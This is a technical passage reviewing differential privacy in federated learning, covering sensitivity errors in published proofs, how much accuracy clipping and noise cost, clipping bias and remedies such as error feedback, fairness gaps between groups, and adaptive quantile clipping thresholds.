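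Several local steps make the problem harder even with clipped gradients. *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (2024) splits the distance between two runs into a data part and a model part. The data part comes from training on different records. The model part comes from the resulting change in the other records' gradients, which Heikkilä's proof appears to omit. NbAFL's calculation does not include the model part either.

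### Corrections and later use

The journal that published the original also published a correction, *Comment on 'Federated Learning with Differential Privacy'* (Rajkumar, Goswami and colleagues, 2022). They argue that some of the derivations are invalid and that the resulting bounds fail for some loss functions. They derive the best sensitivity bound that holds for all losses and revise the noise formulas for the clients and the server.

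The old formula was still in use after the correction. Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning*, repeat the average-of-minimisers step and again arrive at 2C/m for clipped models. But their clients take a single gradient step per round, without clipping the gradient, so they don't compute a minimiser.

Their noise formula also uses the wrong sampling rate. They set q = 1/N, but every client takes part in every round, so q should be 1. Each client therefore adds only 1/√N of the noise that the formula would require with q = 1. That share would be reasonable if secure aggregation hid the individual uploads, but their threat model includes a server that inspects them. One of their settings is ε = 100 with δ = 0.01, as in the 2019 experiments.

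Other recent papers avoid the mistake by not dividing. *Federated Cross-Domain Click-Through Rate Prediction With Large Language Model Augmentation* (2025) considers datasets that differ in one record, clips the client's whole gradient to length θ and uses a sensitivity of 2θ. *Personalized and Multi-View Representation for Federated Cold-Start Recommendation* (2026) also sets the sensitivity to twice its clipping threshold.

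*LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026) lets each client take E steps with whole gradients clipped to length G, and uses a sensitivity of 2ηEG. This is correct because two runs from the same shared model can each move at most ηEG. However, the algorithm adds noise only to layers whose weights exceed a threshold, so the client uploads the other layers without protection.

### The convergence bound and the best number of rounds

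The second half of the 2019 paper asks how well NbAFL trains. Let F* be the lowest possible loss and Θ the gap between the starting loss and F*. Theorem 2 bounds the expected gap after T rounds:

E[F − F*] ≤ PᵀΘ + (κ₁T/ε + κ₀T²/ε²)(1 − Pᵀ).

P is a number below 1 when training converges, and κ₁ and κ₀ depend on the loss, the noise constant c, the number of records and the number of clients. The first term is the part of the starting gap that training has not yet closed, and it shrinks every round. The rest is error from the noise, and it grows with T because spreading a fixed privacy budget over more rounds requires more noise in each.

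The bound is therefore smallest at an intermediate number of rounds. With the illustrative values Θ = 1, P = 0.9, κ₁/ε = 0.005 and κ₀/ε² = 0.0001, it is 0.39 after 10 rounds, reaches its minimum of 0.24 at 22 rounds and rises to 0.50 at 50. In the MNIST experiments, the loss also fell and then rose as Wei and colleagues increased the planned number of rounds.

An optimum of this kind is plausible whatever the exact formula, and Auddy and colleagues saw one in their simulations, but its location depends on how much noise is added. Wei and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to T. If it grew with √T, as Gaussian composition allows, the best T in the example would rise from 22 to about 50 and the bound would fall to 0.045. Correcting the sensitivity would have the opposite effect, because it requires more noise. Ten times as much noise would cut the best T to 4, and with 100 times as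 much, the bound would be lowest with no training at all.

The proof also doesn't account for clipping, and it assumes a convex loss, which the MNIST network doesn't have. The formula is a guide to the trade-off rather than a way to choose T for a real model.

### Does the proof misuse an inequality?

Talaei and Izadi (2024), in *Comments on "Federated Learning with Differential Privacy"*, argue that Theorem 2 itself is wrong. Their objection concerns one step of the proof, which starts from a bound on the change in loss over a round:

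E[change in F] ≤ λ₂‖∇F‖² + λ₁‖∇F‖ E‖n‖ + λ₀ E‖n‖².

Here n is the noise on the average model, and

λ₂ = −1/μ + ρB/μ² + ρB²/(2μ²),

where ρ limits how fast the gradient can change and B measures how much the clients' gradients differ. The proof then uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large whenever the loss is far from its minimum: ‖∇F‖² ≥ 2a(F − F*) for some a > 0. Wei and colleagues replace λ₂‖∇F‖² with 2aλ₂(F − F*), and this gives P = 1 + 2aλ₂.

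The replacement is valid when λ₂ is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. Talaei and Izadi object that it puts a smaller quantity in place of ‖∇F‖², although an upper bound only permits a larger one. Their objection would be correct if λ₂ were positive, but the method converges only if λ₂ is negative. Otherwise P is at least 1 and the first term never shrinks. The formula gives a negative λ₂ whenever the proximal term is strong enough, specifically when μ > ρB + ρB²/2.

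For example, if ρ = 1, B = 1 and μ = 3, then λ₂ is −1/6. Let a = 0.3, so P = 0.9, and suppose F − F* and ‖∇F‖² are both 1. The original term is then −0.167 and its replacement is −0.1. The replacement is larger, as an upper bound requires, so this step of the 2019 proof is valid.

The alternative that Talaei and Izadi propose has the very problem they set out to fix. They replace ‖∇F‖² with its maximum, β², and obtain

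Θ + λ₂β²T + k₁T²/ε + k₀T³/ε²,

where k₁ and k₀ are new constants. With λ₂ negative, putting in the largest gradient makes the term smaller, so the result is no longer an upper bound. Removing the noise makes the failure obvious, because only Θ + λ₂β²T remains. With Θ = 1, β = 1 and λ₂ = −1/6, this falls below zero at the seventh round, but the loss can never be lower than its own minimum. If λ₂ is positive, the new bound is valid but only grows with T, so it cannot show that training helps.

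Two of the smaller corrections are right. One changes the first part of λ₁ from 1/μ to 1, because the noise enters the average model at full strength. The other restores a factor of 2 that the 2019 analysis lost when it inserted the sensitivity.

### The missing model dimension

The 2019 proof contains a larger error that neither side of this exchange noticed. If a model has d parameters and each carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared length of the noise is dσ². The proof instead uses Nσ², where N is the number of clients. Talaei and Izadi copy that expression into their own bound.

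For the MNIST network, d is about 203,500 and N is 50. Replacing N with d multiplies κ₀ by about 4,000 and κ₁ by about 64. Zhao, Cui and colleagues include d in their own convergence bound, although they use the inherited sensitivity.

Because of the mistake, the published bound also understates some of the benefit of having more clients. When the server tops up the noise and the number of records per client stays fixed, the σ of the noise in the average is proportional to 1/N. The noise terms should therefore fall as 1/N and 1/N², rather than as 1/√N and 1/N as in the published bound.

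## How much accuracy do clipping and noise cost?

Clipping shrinks some updates more than others, so the average can point in the wrong direction, and extra rounds don't correct that. Noise makes every step less accurate, and its total size grows with the number of parameters, but it has mean zero, so it doesn't push the model in any particular direction.

### How large the noise is

When the server adds the noise, each coordinate of an average over n clients carries noise with standard deviation zC/n. For a model with d parameters, the expected squared length of the noise is d(zC/n)², so its length is about

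zC√d/n.

With d = 1,000,000 parameters and a noise multiplier of z = 1, the noise in the average update has a length of about 10C for 100 clients and 0.2C for 5,000. The average update before noise is added is never longer than C. This is why DP-FedAvg needed thousands of users per round.

More rounds don't improve the ratio of noise to signal. Suppose every client takes part in all T rounds and the updates keep pointing the same way, so their sum grows in proportion to T. For a fixed z, the sum of the independent noise vectors grows with √T. But a fixed privacy budget requires z to grow with √T as well, so the total noise also grows in proportion to T. The noise on the whole run, relative to the largest possible signal, is z₁√d/n, where z₁ is the multiplier that would use the whole budget in one round. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, z₁ is 3.73, so the ratio is 37 for 100 clients and 0.75 for 5,000.

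The length of the noise vector alone exaggerates the damage. If the loss is roughly quadratic around the current model, noise with standard deviation σ on each coordinate raises the expected loss by σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures in all d directions. Noise in a flat direction therefore doesn't raise the loss. Neural networks usually have many nearly flat directions, so the same amount of noise can raise the loss by very different amounts in two models of the same size.

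### How clipping biases the average

If every update has the same length, clipping multiplies the average by a single factor, which works like a lower learning rate. The bias appears when lengths differ. Suppose three clients train one parameter and send updates of 1, 1 and −5. The average is −1. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, the updates become 1, 1 and −1, and their average is +1/3, so the model moves in the opposite direction.

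Clipping can also stop training. *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (Islamov, Horváth and colleagues, 2025) restates an example from 2020 in which two clients have the losses ½(x − 3)² and ½(x + 3)². The best shared value is x = 0. With C = 1, at any x between −2 and 2, one client's clipped gradient is −1 and the other's is +1. These cancel, so a model that starts at x = 2 stays there.

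Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, compare clipping the update with clipping the whole model, the method NbAFL uses. They prove that whole-model clipping can fail whatever the learning rate and the number of local steps. For example, three clients could have losses ½(x − bᵢ)², where b₁ = b₂ = −0.5C and b₃ = 7C. The best shared value is the mean, 2C, but every clipped model has magnitude at most C, so their average can't reach it. If local training takes each client halfway to its own optimum, the shared model settles at 0.25C.

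Clipping each update doesn't limit how far the model can move in total, because many short steps can cover any distance. For linear regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that with any fixed clipping threshold C, some choice of learning rate and number of local steps reaches the best model. One such choice is a single local step with a learning rate low enough that no client's update exceeds C at the optimum. Under differential privacy, this choice makes the noise larger relative to the updates, because the lower learning rate shrinks the updates while the noise stays proportional to C.

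Clipping sometimes helps. In another of their examples, three clients have the losses ½(x − 4)², ½(2x − 1)² and ½(6x + 1)², and the best shared value is 0. If each client trains until it reaches its own optimum, plain federated averaging settles at the mean of 4, 1/2 and −1/6, which is 13/9. Clipping with C = 1 brings the result down to 2/3 because it limits the first client's update. If each client instead takes a single gradient step per round, clipping at 1 makes the result worse, moving it from 0 to 1/2.

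### The convergence bound

Zhang and colleagues bound how large the gradient of the overall loss f can remain after T rounds with P of N clients per round and Q local steps. A small gradient means that training has nearly settled, though not necessarily at the best model. The quantity they bound is the average of ᾱ‖∇f‖², where ᾱ is the typical factor by which clipping multiplies an update. With C at half the typical length, ᾱ is about one half, so the same bound allows a squared gradient twice as large. The bound is the sum of these terms:

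| Term | Source of the error |
|---|---|
| 4(f₀ − f*)/(η_g η_l QT) | The gap between the starting loss f₀ and the lowest loss f*, which training closes over time |
| 12.5 η_l² LQ(σ_l² + 6Qσ_g²) | Clients drifting apart during local training |
| 6 η_g η_l L σ_l²/P | Randomness from training on small batches |
| 2 η_g L d σ²/(η_l PQ) | Privacy noise |
| 4G² × the average difference between clipping factors, plus a similar term with squares | Clipping bias |

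Here η_l and η_g are the client and server learning rates, L is an upper bound on how fast gradients change, and G is an upper bound on their length. σ_l measures the randomness of a client's gradients, and σ_g measures the differences between clients. σ is the noise on one client's update.

The clipping term has two parts. One comes from the randomness of a client's batches and disappears if the client uses all its data at every step. The other comes from differences between clients' expected update lengths, and local computation can't remove it. This second part is zero if the expected lengths are equal, even if the updates point in different directions.

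To find the best rate, Zhang and colleagues set C so high that clipping never shortens an update. They insert the noise variance needed for the privacy budget, which is proportional to C²PT ln(1/δ)/(N²ε²). The product A = η_g η_l QT measures how far the model can move in the whole run. The bound's first term falls as 1/A, and its noise term grows as A × d ln(1/δ)/(N²ε²). The two balance when A is proportional to Nε/√(d ln(1/δ)), and the bound is then of order √d/(Nε), ignoring logarithms.

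The rate combines d, N and ε in the same way as the noise ratio z₁√d/n, because z₁ is roughly proportional to 1/ε. N is the total number of clients, not the number per round, because random sampling lowers the noise that the privacy budget requires. But the rate leaves out clipping bias and assumes bounded gradients, which neural networks don't guarantee. Shulgin, Malinovsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* that this common assumption effectively hides the harm from clipping.

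### What the experiments show

To isolate the effect of clipping, Zhang and colleagues first trained two image classifiers without noise. They set the clipping threshold C to half the average update length in ordinary federated averaging. On handwritten digits from the EMNIST dataset, clipping lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 0.19 percentage points when all clients held the same mix of digits, and by 3.60 points when each client held mostly two digits. ResNet-18 lost only 0.02 and 0.10 points. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, AlexNet lost 4.83 points with even data and 7.30 with uneven data, while ResNet-18 lost 0.53 and 1.55. ResNet-18's update lengths varied less between clients, which fits the theory.

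The next experiments added noise, with 1,920 clients, 80 per round, 32 local steps and δ = 10⁻⁵. The clipping threshold was again half the average update length. Data was distributed unevenly across clients for EMNIST and evenly for CIFAR-10.

| Data and model | Parameters | ε | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Points lost to clipping | Further points lost to noise | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
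| EMNIST, two-layer network | 159,000 | 1.5 | 94.0% | 1.84 | 0.29 | 91.9% |
| EMNIST, AlexNet | 3.3 million | 1.5 | 96.4% | 1.47 | 0.16 | 94.8% |
| EMNIST, MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 1.5 | 97.8% | 0.35 | 1.62 | 95.8% |
| EMNIST, ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | 5 | 95.2% | −0.15 | 3.76 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, two-layer network | 616,000 | 1.5 | 51.9% | 7.39 | 0.90 | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 3.3 million | 1.5 | 66.0% | 4.83 | −0.18 | 61.4% |
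| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | 1.5 | 76.4% | 0.53 | 5.15 | 70.7% |

ResNet-18 lost almost no accuracy to clipping but more than any other model to noise, even on EMNIST, where its privacy budget was looser. Parameter count can't fully explain this, because MobileNetV2 is smaller than AlexNet but lost ten times as much to noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that depth also matters, since L can grow exponentially with the number of layers. They conjecture that the best choice is a well-structured network without too many layers or parameters. On CIFAR-10, however, the largest network was still nine points more accurate than the next best.

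The negative accuracy losses suggest that differences of a few tenths of a point are due to chance. The CIFAR-10 clients also had unusually similar data. Together they held 960,000 images drawn from a training set of 50,000, so an average image appeared on about 19 clients. Real clients' data overlap much less, so clipping would probably reduce their accuracy more.

### Reducing the clipping bias

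Raising the clipping threshold C reduces the bias but increases the noise, so some methods adapt C during training to balance the two. Other methods change what the client clips.

*On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* (Das, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) replaces clipping with normalisation, which scales every update to length exactly C. The sensitivity under the add-or-remove rule is still C, and the noise is proportional to C with either method. Clipping leaves short updates unchanged, while normalisation lengthens them to C, which improves the ratio of signal to noise. At ε = 5, normalisation beat clipping by more than 2.8 percentage points on CIFAR-100, 2.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

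Normalisation can add its own bias because it discards each update's length. If two clients send 0.1 and −1, clipping at 1 leaves their average at −0.45, but normalising turns them into 1 and −1, which average to 0. The analysis by Das and colleagues therefore favours normalisation when a poor starting point matters more than differences between clients, or when training can run for many rounds.

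Error feedback addresses the bias directly. Each client stores an estimate of its gradient, uploads only the clipped difference between the true gradient and that estimate, and adds the same clipped difference to the estimate. In the two-client example at x = 2, the gradients are −1 and 5, and both estimates start at 0. After one upload the estimates are −1 and 1, which cancel as before. After the second they are −1 and 2, with an average of 0.5, so the model starts to move towards 0. Without noise, the estimates eventually get close enough to the gradients that clipping has no effect.

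Privacy noise spoils this because it builds up in the server's running total of the noisy differences. Islamov and colleagues smooth the gradients on each client and scale down each addition to the server's total. They prove an error rate of order √d/(ε√n) for n clients that add their noise locally. Earlier work had reached this rate only by assuming bounded gradients, similar clients or full-batch training.

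Error feedback has improved accuracy only slightly in practice so far. In tests on CIFAR-10 without noise, ordinary clipping lost accuracy steadily as the clipping threshold C shrank, while error feedback was much more stable. In tests with noise on MNIST, split between 25 clients with ε from 3 to 27, error feedback slightly beat ordinary clipping on a fully connected network and only matched it on a convolutional one. If noise causes most of the accuracy loss, removing the clipping bias can recover only the rest.

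Client memories also complicate privacy amplification by sampling, since they carry private information from round to round. Islamov and colleagues have no proof of amplification without assuming bounded gradients. Shulgin and colleagues prove it for Fed-α-NormEC, which combines error feedback with a smoothed normalisation, v/(α + ‖v‖), that keeps the norm of every upload below 1. In their pseudocode, however, every client trains and updates its memory in every round and only the sampled clients upload, so sampling reduces communication but not computation.

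In their CIFAR-10 test, sampling a quarter of the clients reached 65% accuracy after about 1,200 uploads, while full participation needed nearly 4,500. The best setting reached about 70%. That is not a measured accuracy at ε = 8, even though the noise formula used that value. The formula multiplied the noise by a tuning parameter, which the researchers varied to simulate different privacy levels. Islamov and colleagues add that the underlying method can fail to converge when clients train on small batches, because its guarantee requires gradients over all of a client's data.

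### Making the model tolerate noise

Noise does less damage where the loss is flat, so a client can look for flat regions during local training. *Make Landscape Flatter in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DP-FedSAM, which does this with sharpness-aware minimisation. At each local step, the client shifts its parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. Each step therefore takes two gradient computations. In the paper's tests, DP-FedSAM also produced shorter updates, so clipping removed less.

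They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 500 clients, a tenth of them per round:

| ε | DP-FedAvg | DP-FedSAM | DP-FedSAM with sparse updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38.2% | 39.9% | 39.0% |
| 6 | 43.9% | 47.9% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 46.7% | 51.3% | 53.6% |
| 10 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 56.4% |

The gain almost disappears at ε = 4. The privacy budgets are also weaker than they look, because δ was 1/500, the reciprocal of the number of clients, and should be much smaller.

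The server can also improve accuracy by estimating curvature from the noisy gradients and rescaling each step accordingly, as Nair and colleagues do in DP-FedSOFIM. This is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. At a record-level ε of 10, final accuracy was 4.55 points higher than with plain private gradient descent on CIFAR-10 and 5.16 points higher on PathMNIST, a medical imaging dataset. DP-FedSOFIM also needed about a fifth as many rounds to reach 95% of the plain method's final accuracy. These experiments froze the feature-extracting layers of a ResNet-20, which itself avoids most of the noise.

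### Training fewer parameters

Large language models have billions of parameters, so adding noise to all of them would make the total noise very large. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 8, this reduces the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 256, from 16.8 million to 65,536. With the same z, C and number of clients, the noise vector is √256 = 16 times shorter.

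Some of that advantage is lost when the matrices are multiplied. If B carries noise E and A carries noise F, the correction becomes

(B + E)(A + F) = BA + EA + BF + EF.

The last term grows with the square of the noise level. Freezing A removes both terms that contain F but limits the model to learning corrections that fit the fixed A. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) calls this a dilemma between amplified noise and limited learning, and proposes a sketching method, FedASK, that updates both matrices.

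Averaging B and A separately causes an error even without noise. If one client has B = A = 1 and another has B = A = −1, both corrections BA equal 1, but the averaged matrices are 0 and so is their product. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025), designed for language models on users' devices, stacks the clients' matrices side by side, so their product is the sum of the individual corrections. The server then needs each client's noised matrices separately, so secure aggregation can't hide them in a sum, and every client has to add enough noise to protect its own upload. Stacking also increases the nominal rank of the combined correction with each client. With 1,000 clients at rank 8 it reaches 8,000, although a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have rank at most 4,096.

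*Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) concludes that private federated LoRA methods still have noticeable performance losses, even though it targets only record-level privacy.

### Limits that no method can beat

Better algorithms can't fully eliminate the drop in accuracy. Das and colleagues cite a 2014 proof that, for convex losses with bounded gradients, the worst-case excess loss of private training on n records must be of order √(d ln(1/δ))/(nε).

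Auddy and colleagues prove a limit for federated estimation in which each client protects its records from the server as well as from outsiders. If client i holds nᵢ records, then for privacy levels μ below 1 the worst-case mean squared error of any method is at least about

d / Σᵢ min(nᵢ, nᵢ²μ²/d),

ignoring constants and a logarithm of μ. Without privacy, the error would be d divided by the total number of records. The minimum therefore gives the number of records that a client's data is effectively worth.

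With d = 100 and μ = 0.5, a client with 100 records contributes as much as 25 records would without privacy. Above d/μ² = 400 records, a client contributes its full count, so one with 1,000 records contributes all 1,000. Ten clients with 100 records each contribute the equivalent of 250 records in total, a quarter of what one client with all 1,000 would contribute.

Two known approaches come within logarithmic factors of this limit. One collects noisy gradients from every client at every step, and the other, FedHybrid, does the same but starts from an averaged model. A single round of federated averaging does worse when many clients hold little data each, because every local estimate is biased and averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. In simulations with 20,000 records in total, the error of single-round averaging rose sharply as Auddy and colleagues divided the data among more clients.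 Adding one Newton step on each client, which uses local curvature to correct the estimate, largely prevented this increase.

The lower bound covers strongly convex problems and assumes that clients use fresh records in every round, so it doesn't apply to neural networks. It also assumes that the server sees each upload. With secure aggregation, clients can split the noise between them, which may allow a smaller error.

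*Federated Estimation of Loading Spaces in Tensor Factor Models under Differential Privacy* (2026) has a result with the same structure. It studies how to find the common factors behind multi-dimensional data when each client uploads only once. When the factors are strong, the accuracy of its method matches its lower bound up to logarithmic terms. In both papers the clients' contributions add up, so one client with plenty of data can improve the estimate much more than several clients with little.

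### Who loses the most accuracy

Some clients can lose much more accuracy than an average loss of a few points suggests. Suppose 90 of 100 clients send updates of length 0.5 in one direction, and ten clients with unusual data, which the model fits poorly, send updates of length 5 in another. Clipping at C = 1 leaves the majority's updates unchanged and shortens the minority's from 5 to 1. The average update then has 0.45 in the majority's direction and 0.1 in the minority's, while the noise is equally strong in both.

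*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) raised the concern that differential privacy reduces accuracy more for some groups than others, and included DP-FedAvg in its experiments. *Enforcing fairness in private federated learning* (2021) later measured the effect on an "unfair" variant of the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, with 100 clients per round and ε = 2. The accuracy gap between groups was 13 points without clipping or noise. Clipping alone raised it to almost 17 points, and adding noise raised it to more than 40. Overall accuracy fell from over 94% with clipping alone to 80.7% when noise was added.

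Most of the increase came from noise, so a larger population should help. When the researchers calculated the noise as if there were 100 or 1,000 times as many clients, the gap was still more than 15 points, about what clipping alone had produced. Their remedy, a fairness constraint added to training, more than halved the remaining gap in both cases but reduced overall accuracy by about 5 and 2 points, respectively.

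How much accuracy a group loses depends less on its size than on whether its gradients are long enough to be clipped. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) examined centralised training with clipped and noised gradients. In one experiment, accuracy fell by 7 points on the well-represented classes and by 68 points on the rare one, but on two tabular datasets, Adult and Dutch, the minority group did not consistently lose more than the majority.

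Client-level privacy inevitably reduces accuracy somewhat for very small groups. Suppose only one client has a certain kind of data. If the model reliably performs well on that data only when that client takes part, its performance reveals whether the client participated. The guarantee weakens as more clients share a pattern, so the model can learn more of it.

Operators can measure these gaps without learning which group anyone belongs to if each client adds local noise to its report. *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure* (Juarez and Korolova, 2022) bounds the error of the gap estimated this way. The error falls rapidly at realistic numbers of clients.

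## How should the clipping threshold be set?

A low clipping threshold C shortens many updates, while a high one adds more noise to spare only a few long updates from clipping. Suppose 1,000 clients train a model with 40,000 parameters at noise multiplier z = 1, so the noise on the average update has length 0.2C. The clients form ten groups of 100, whose updates have lengths 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 6. If all the updates point the same way, their average before clipping and noise has length 1.46.

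| C | Clients clipped | Average after clipping | Lost to clipping | Length of noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.16 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.46 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The total error, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two losses, is lowest at C = 1.5. Raising C from 1.5 to 6 reduces clipping for 100 clients but quadruples the noise.

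The server can compensate for a short average update by taking larger steps, but this also amplifies the noise. If all clients' updates pointed in the same direction, a very low threshold would be preferable, because the average is 5 times as long as the noise at C = 0.5 and only 1.2 times as long at C = 6. But the updates usually point in different directions, and larger steps can't restore the clients' relative contributions. The 100 clients with the longest updates contribute 41% of the unclipped sum but only 10% of the sum at C = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues analyse this bias.

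All five rows of the table have the same privacy budget because z is fixed. The noise in *Multi-Objective Optimization for Privacy-Utility Balance in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) also scales with C, so changing C only trades one source of error for another, although the paper describes the choice as a trade-off between privacy and utility.

The clipping threshold C affects privacy when the noise has a fixed size. *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025) studies clients that send their updates by radio and rely on noise in the channel for protection. In this setting, a larger C means a greater privacy loss.

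### One threshold or one per layer

The layer-by-layer clipping of McMahan and colleagues also allows a different threshold for each layer. With thresholds C₁, C₂, …, the whole update has length at most √(C₁² + C₂² + …), and the noise must be scaled to that bound. For example, thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 give a bound of 1.3.

Clipping each layer separately prevents a large change in one layer from shrinking the changes in others. Suppose the changes to two layers have lengths 0.1 and 5. Clipping the whole update to length 1 shrinks them to 0.02 and about 1, so the first layer hardly learns. Clipping each layer to 0.71 gives the same overall bound, but the lengths become 0.1 and 0.71. However, this changes the update's direction, and the clipped update is only 0.71 long even though the noise is scaled for a length of 1.

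*Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that fixed thresholds for each layer gave lower accuracy than clipping the whole gradient. The researchers trained centrally and clipped each record's gradient. On CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy at ε = 3 was 63.1% with whole-gradient clipping and 60.6% with clipping by layer. At ε = 8, it was 73.9% and 67.8%. On a sentiment task, the gap was about two points. Gradients were short in all layers at first and later grew longer in the layers near the input, so no fixed set of thresholds suited the whole run.

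He et al. still wanted to clip by layer because clipping each layer's gradient as soon as it is computed saves memory and time. A federated client that clips one finished update per round gains little from this.

Separate thresholds also let the server add different amounts of noise to different layers. Suppose a layer with 100,000 parameters has a threshold of 0.1 and another with 1,000 parameters has a threshold of 1. Making each layer's noise proportional to its threshold shortens the total noise vector by a factor of 5, compared with equal noise on every parameter. If the two thresholds are swapped, the same rule makes the vector about 40% longer than equal noise would. *Rethinking Layer-wise Gaussian Noise Injection* (2025) criticises earlier methods because they choose this allocation by rule of thumb.

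### Adaptive quantile clipping

Update lengths depend on the model, the data and the learning rate, and they change during training. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, therefore let the threshold follow a chosen quantile of the lengths:

1. The operator chooses a target quantile γ, such as 0.5 for the median.
2. The server sends the selected clients the model and the current threshold C.
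3. Each client sends its clipped update and one bit, which is 1 if the update was no longer than C before clipping and 0 otherwise.
4. The server adds up the bits, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_b, and divides by the number of clients, m. The result, b̃, estimates the share of updates no longer than C.
5. The server replaces C with C × e^(−η(b̃ − γ)), where η = 0.2.

C falls when too many updates fit under the threshold, making b̃ exceed γ, and rises when too few fit. Because the method multiplies C instead of adding to it, it can recover from a starting value that is wrong by orders of magnitude. The bits also work with secure aggregation, since the server needs only their sum.

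The count reveals something about the clients, so it must share the privacy budget with the updates. Subtracting ½ from each bit turns 0 and 1 into −½ and +½, so one client contributes at most ½ to the count. If z_Δ is the noise multiplier on the updates, the two releases together protect a client as well as a single release at multiplier z when

1/z² = 1/z_Δ² + 1/(2σ_b)².

Andrew and colleagues recommend σ_b = m/20. With m = 100 and z = 1, σ_b is 5 and z_Δ is 1.005, so the updates need only 0.5% more noise than with a fixed threshold.

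Suppose 100 clients have the same mix of lengths as in the first example, C is 1.5 and the target is the median. Ninety clients report a 1. If the noise on that count is −3, the server calculates b̃ = 0.87 and multiplies C by e^(−0.2 × 0.37) ≈ 0.93, which gives 1.39 for the next round. The noise on this round's sum of updates has standard deviation 1.005 × 1.5 ≈ 1.51. If the lengths stayed the same and the count had no noise, C would settle at about 1.09 after eight rounds, with half the updates below it.

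The clipping threshold C should start low, because a high starting value adds so much noise in the early rounds that it can ruin the model. If C starts too low, it rises quickly, growing tenfold in 23 rounds when every update exceeds it and the target is the median. Andrew and colleagues started at 0.1 on every task.

Clipping to the median update length was tested on six tasks covering images, text and tag prediction, where typical lengths ranged from 0.22 to 135. It beat the best fixed threshold found in hindsight for each task on three of them, roughly matched it on two and did worse on one, predicting tags for Stack Overflow questions. Aggressive clipping worked better on that task, and the results were unusually sensitive to the threshold. A fixed threshold of 16 gave a recall of 55.1%, and the next one tried, 27.3, gave 51.8%.

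Andrew and colleagues recommend setting the clipping threshold C to the median update norm by default. In their tests, clipping half of the updates usually did little harm, and without noise it sometimes helped. McMahan and colleagues had earlier suggested that C should ideally exceed the norms of nearly all updates.

The experiments used 100 clients per round and values of z up to 0.1, which provide almost no privacy. To estimate how many clients real protection would require, the researchers scaled z and the number of clients up together, which keeps the noise in the averaged update the same. For ε = 5 with a population of one million, this gives between 510 and 13,958 clients per round, depending on the task, though they did not train at those sizes.

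*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which clipping at a fixed quantile leaves a bias that never disappears, and shows that changing the quantile over time can control it. Raising the quantile reduces the bias but increases the noise.

He et al. extended the method to one threshold per layer. Each layer needs its own noisy count, so they used 1% to 10% of the privacy budget for the counts. With these adaptive thresholds, clipping each layer separately performed as well as clipping the whole gradient.

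### When the threshold leaks data

Setting C to the exact median of the update lengths would break the privacy guarantee. Suppose five clients have updates of length 1 and five have updates of length 10, all pointing the same way. An eleventh client, whose update points the same way, then determines the median. If its update has length 1, C is 1 and the clipped updates sum to 11. If its update has length 10, C is 10 and they sum to 65. That one client changes the sum by 54, but the noise in the first case is scaled to a C of only 1.

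Keeping C secret doesn't help, because the amount of noise in the model reveals it. In the quantile method, by contrast, one client can change the count by at most 1, and the noise added to the count hides that change.

Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam (2026) make this mistake with single records in *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism*. They add adaptive thresholds to their earlier scheme, which uses Laplace noise and several servers. In every round, each client sets a threshold for each layer at the exact median of its records' gradient lengths, then scales the noise to that threshold. They treat the threshold as given in their privacy argument, but one record can change it and so alter how the client clips all its other records. The method therefore lacks the privacy guarantee they claim.

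On the task of learning y = x₁ + x₂ + 1 from synthetic data with error-free labels, the adaptive threshold achieved a test loss of 0.00007, compared with 0.0055 for a fixed threshold, and training needed 2,270 rounds instead of 2,436. As the model approaches the exact answer, every gradient shrinks towards zero, and so do the threshold and the noise. Real data rarely allow a perfect fit, so these gains may not carry over. The privacy budget is also large. ε was 0.1 per layer per round, which adds up to 227 for a single layer over 2,270 rounds. zCDP accounting still gives about 34 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and both figures assume that the thresholds leak no information.

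A server can compute the median length of client updates without weakening privacy if the updates are already differentially private when clients upload them, because the computation is then post-processing. In *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), each client adds noise to its clipped gradients during local training, and the server sets the next threshold to the median length of the resulting updates.

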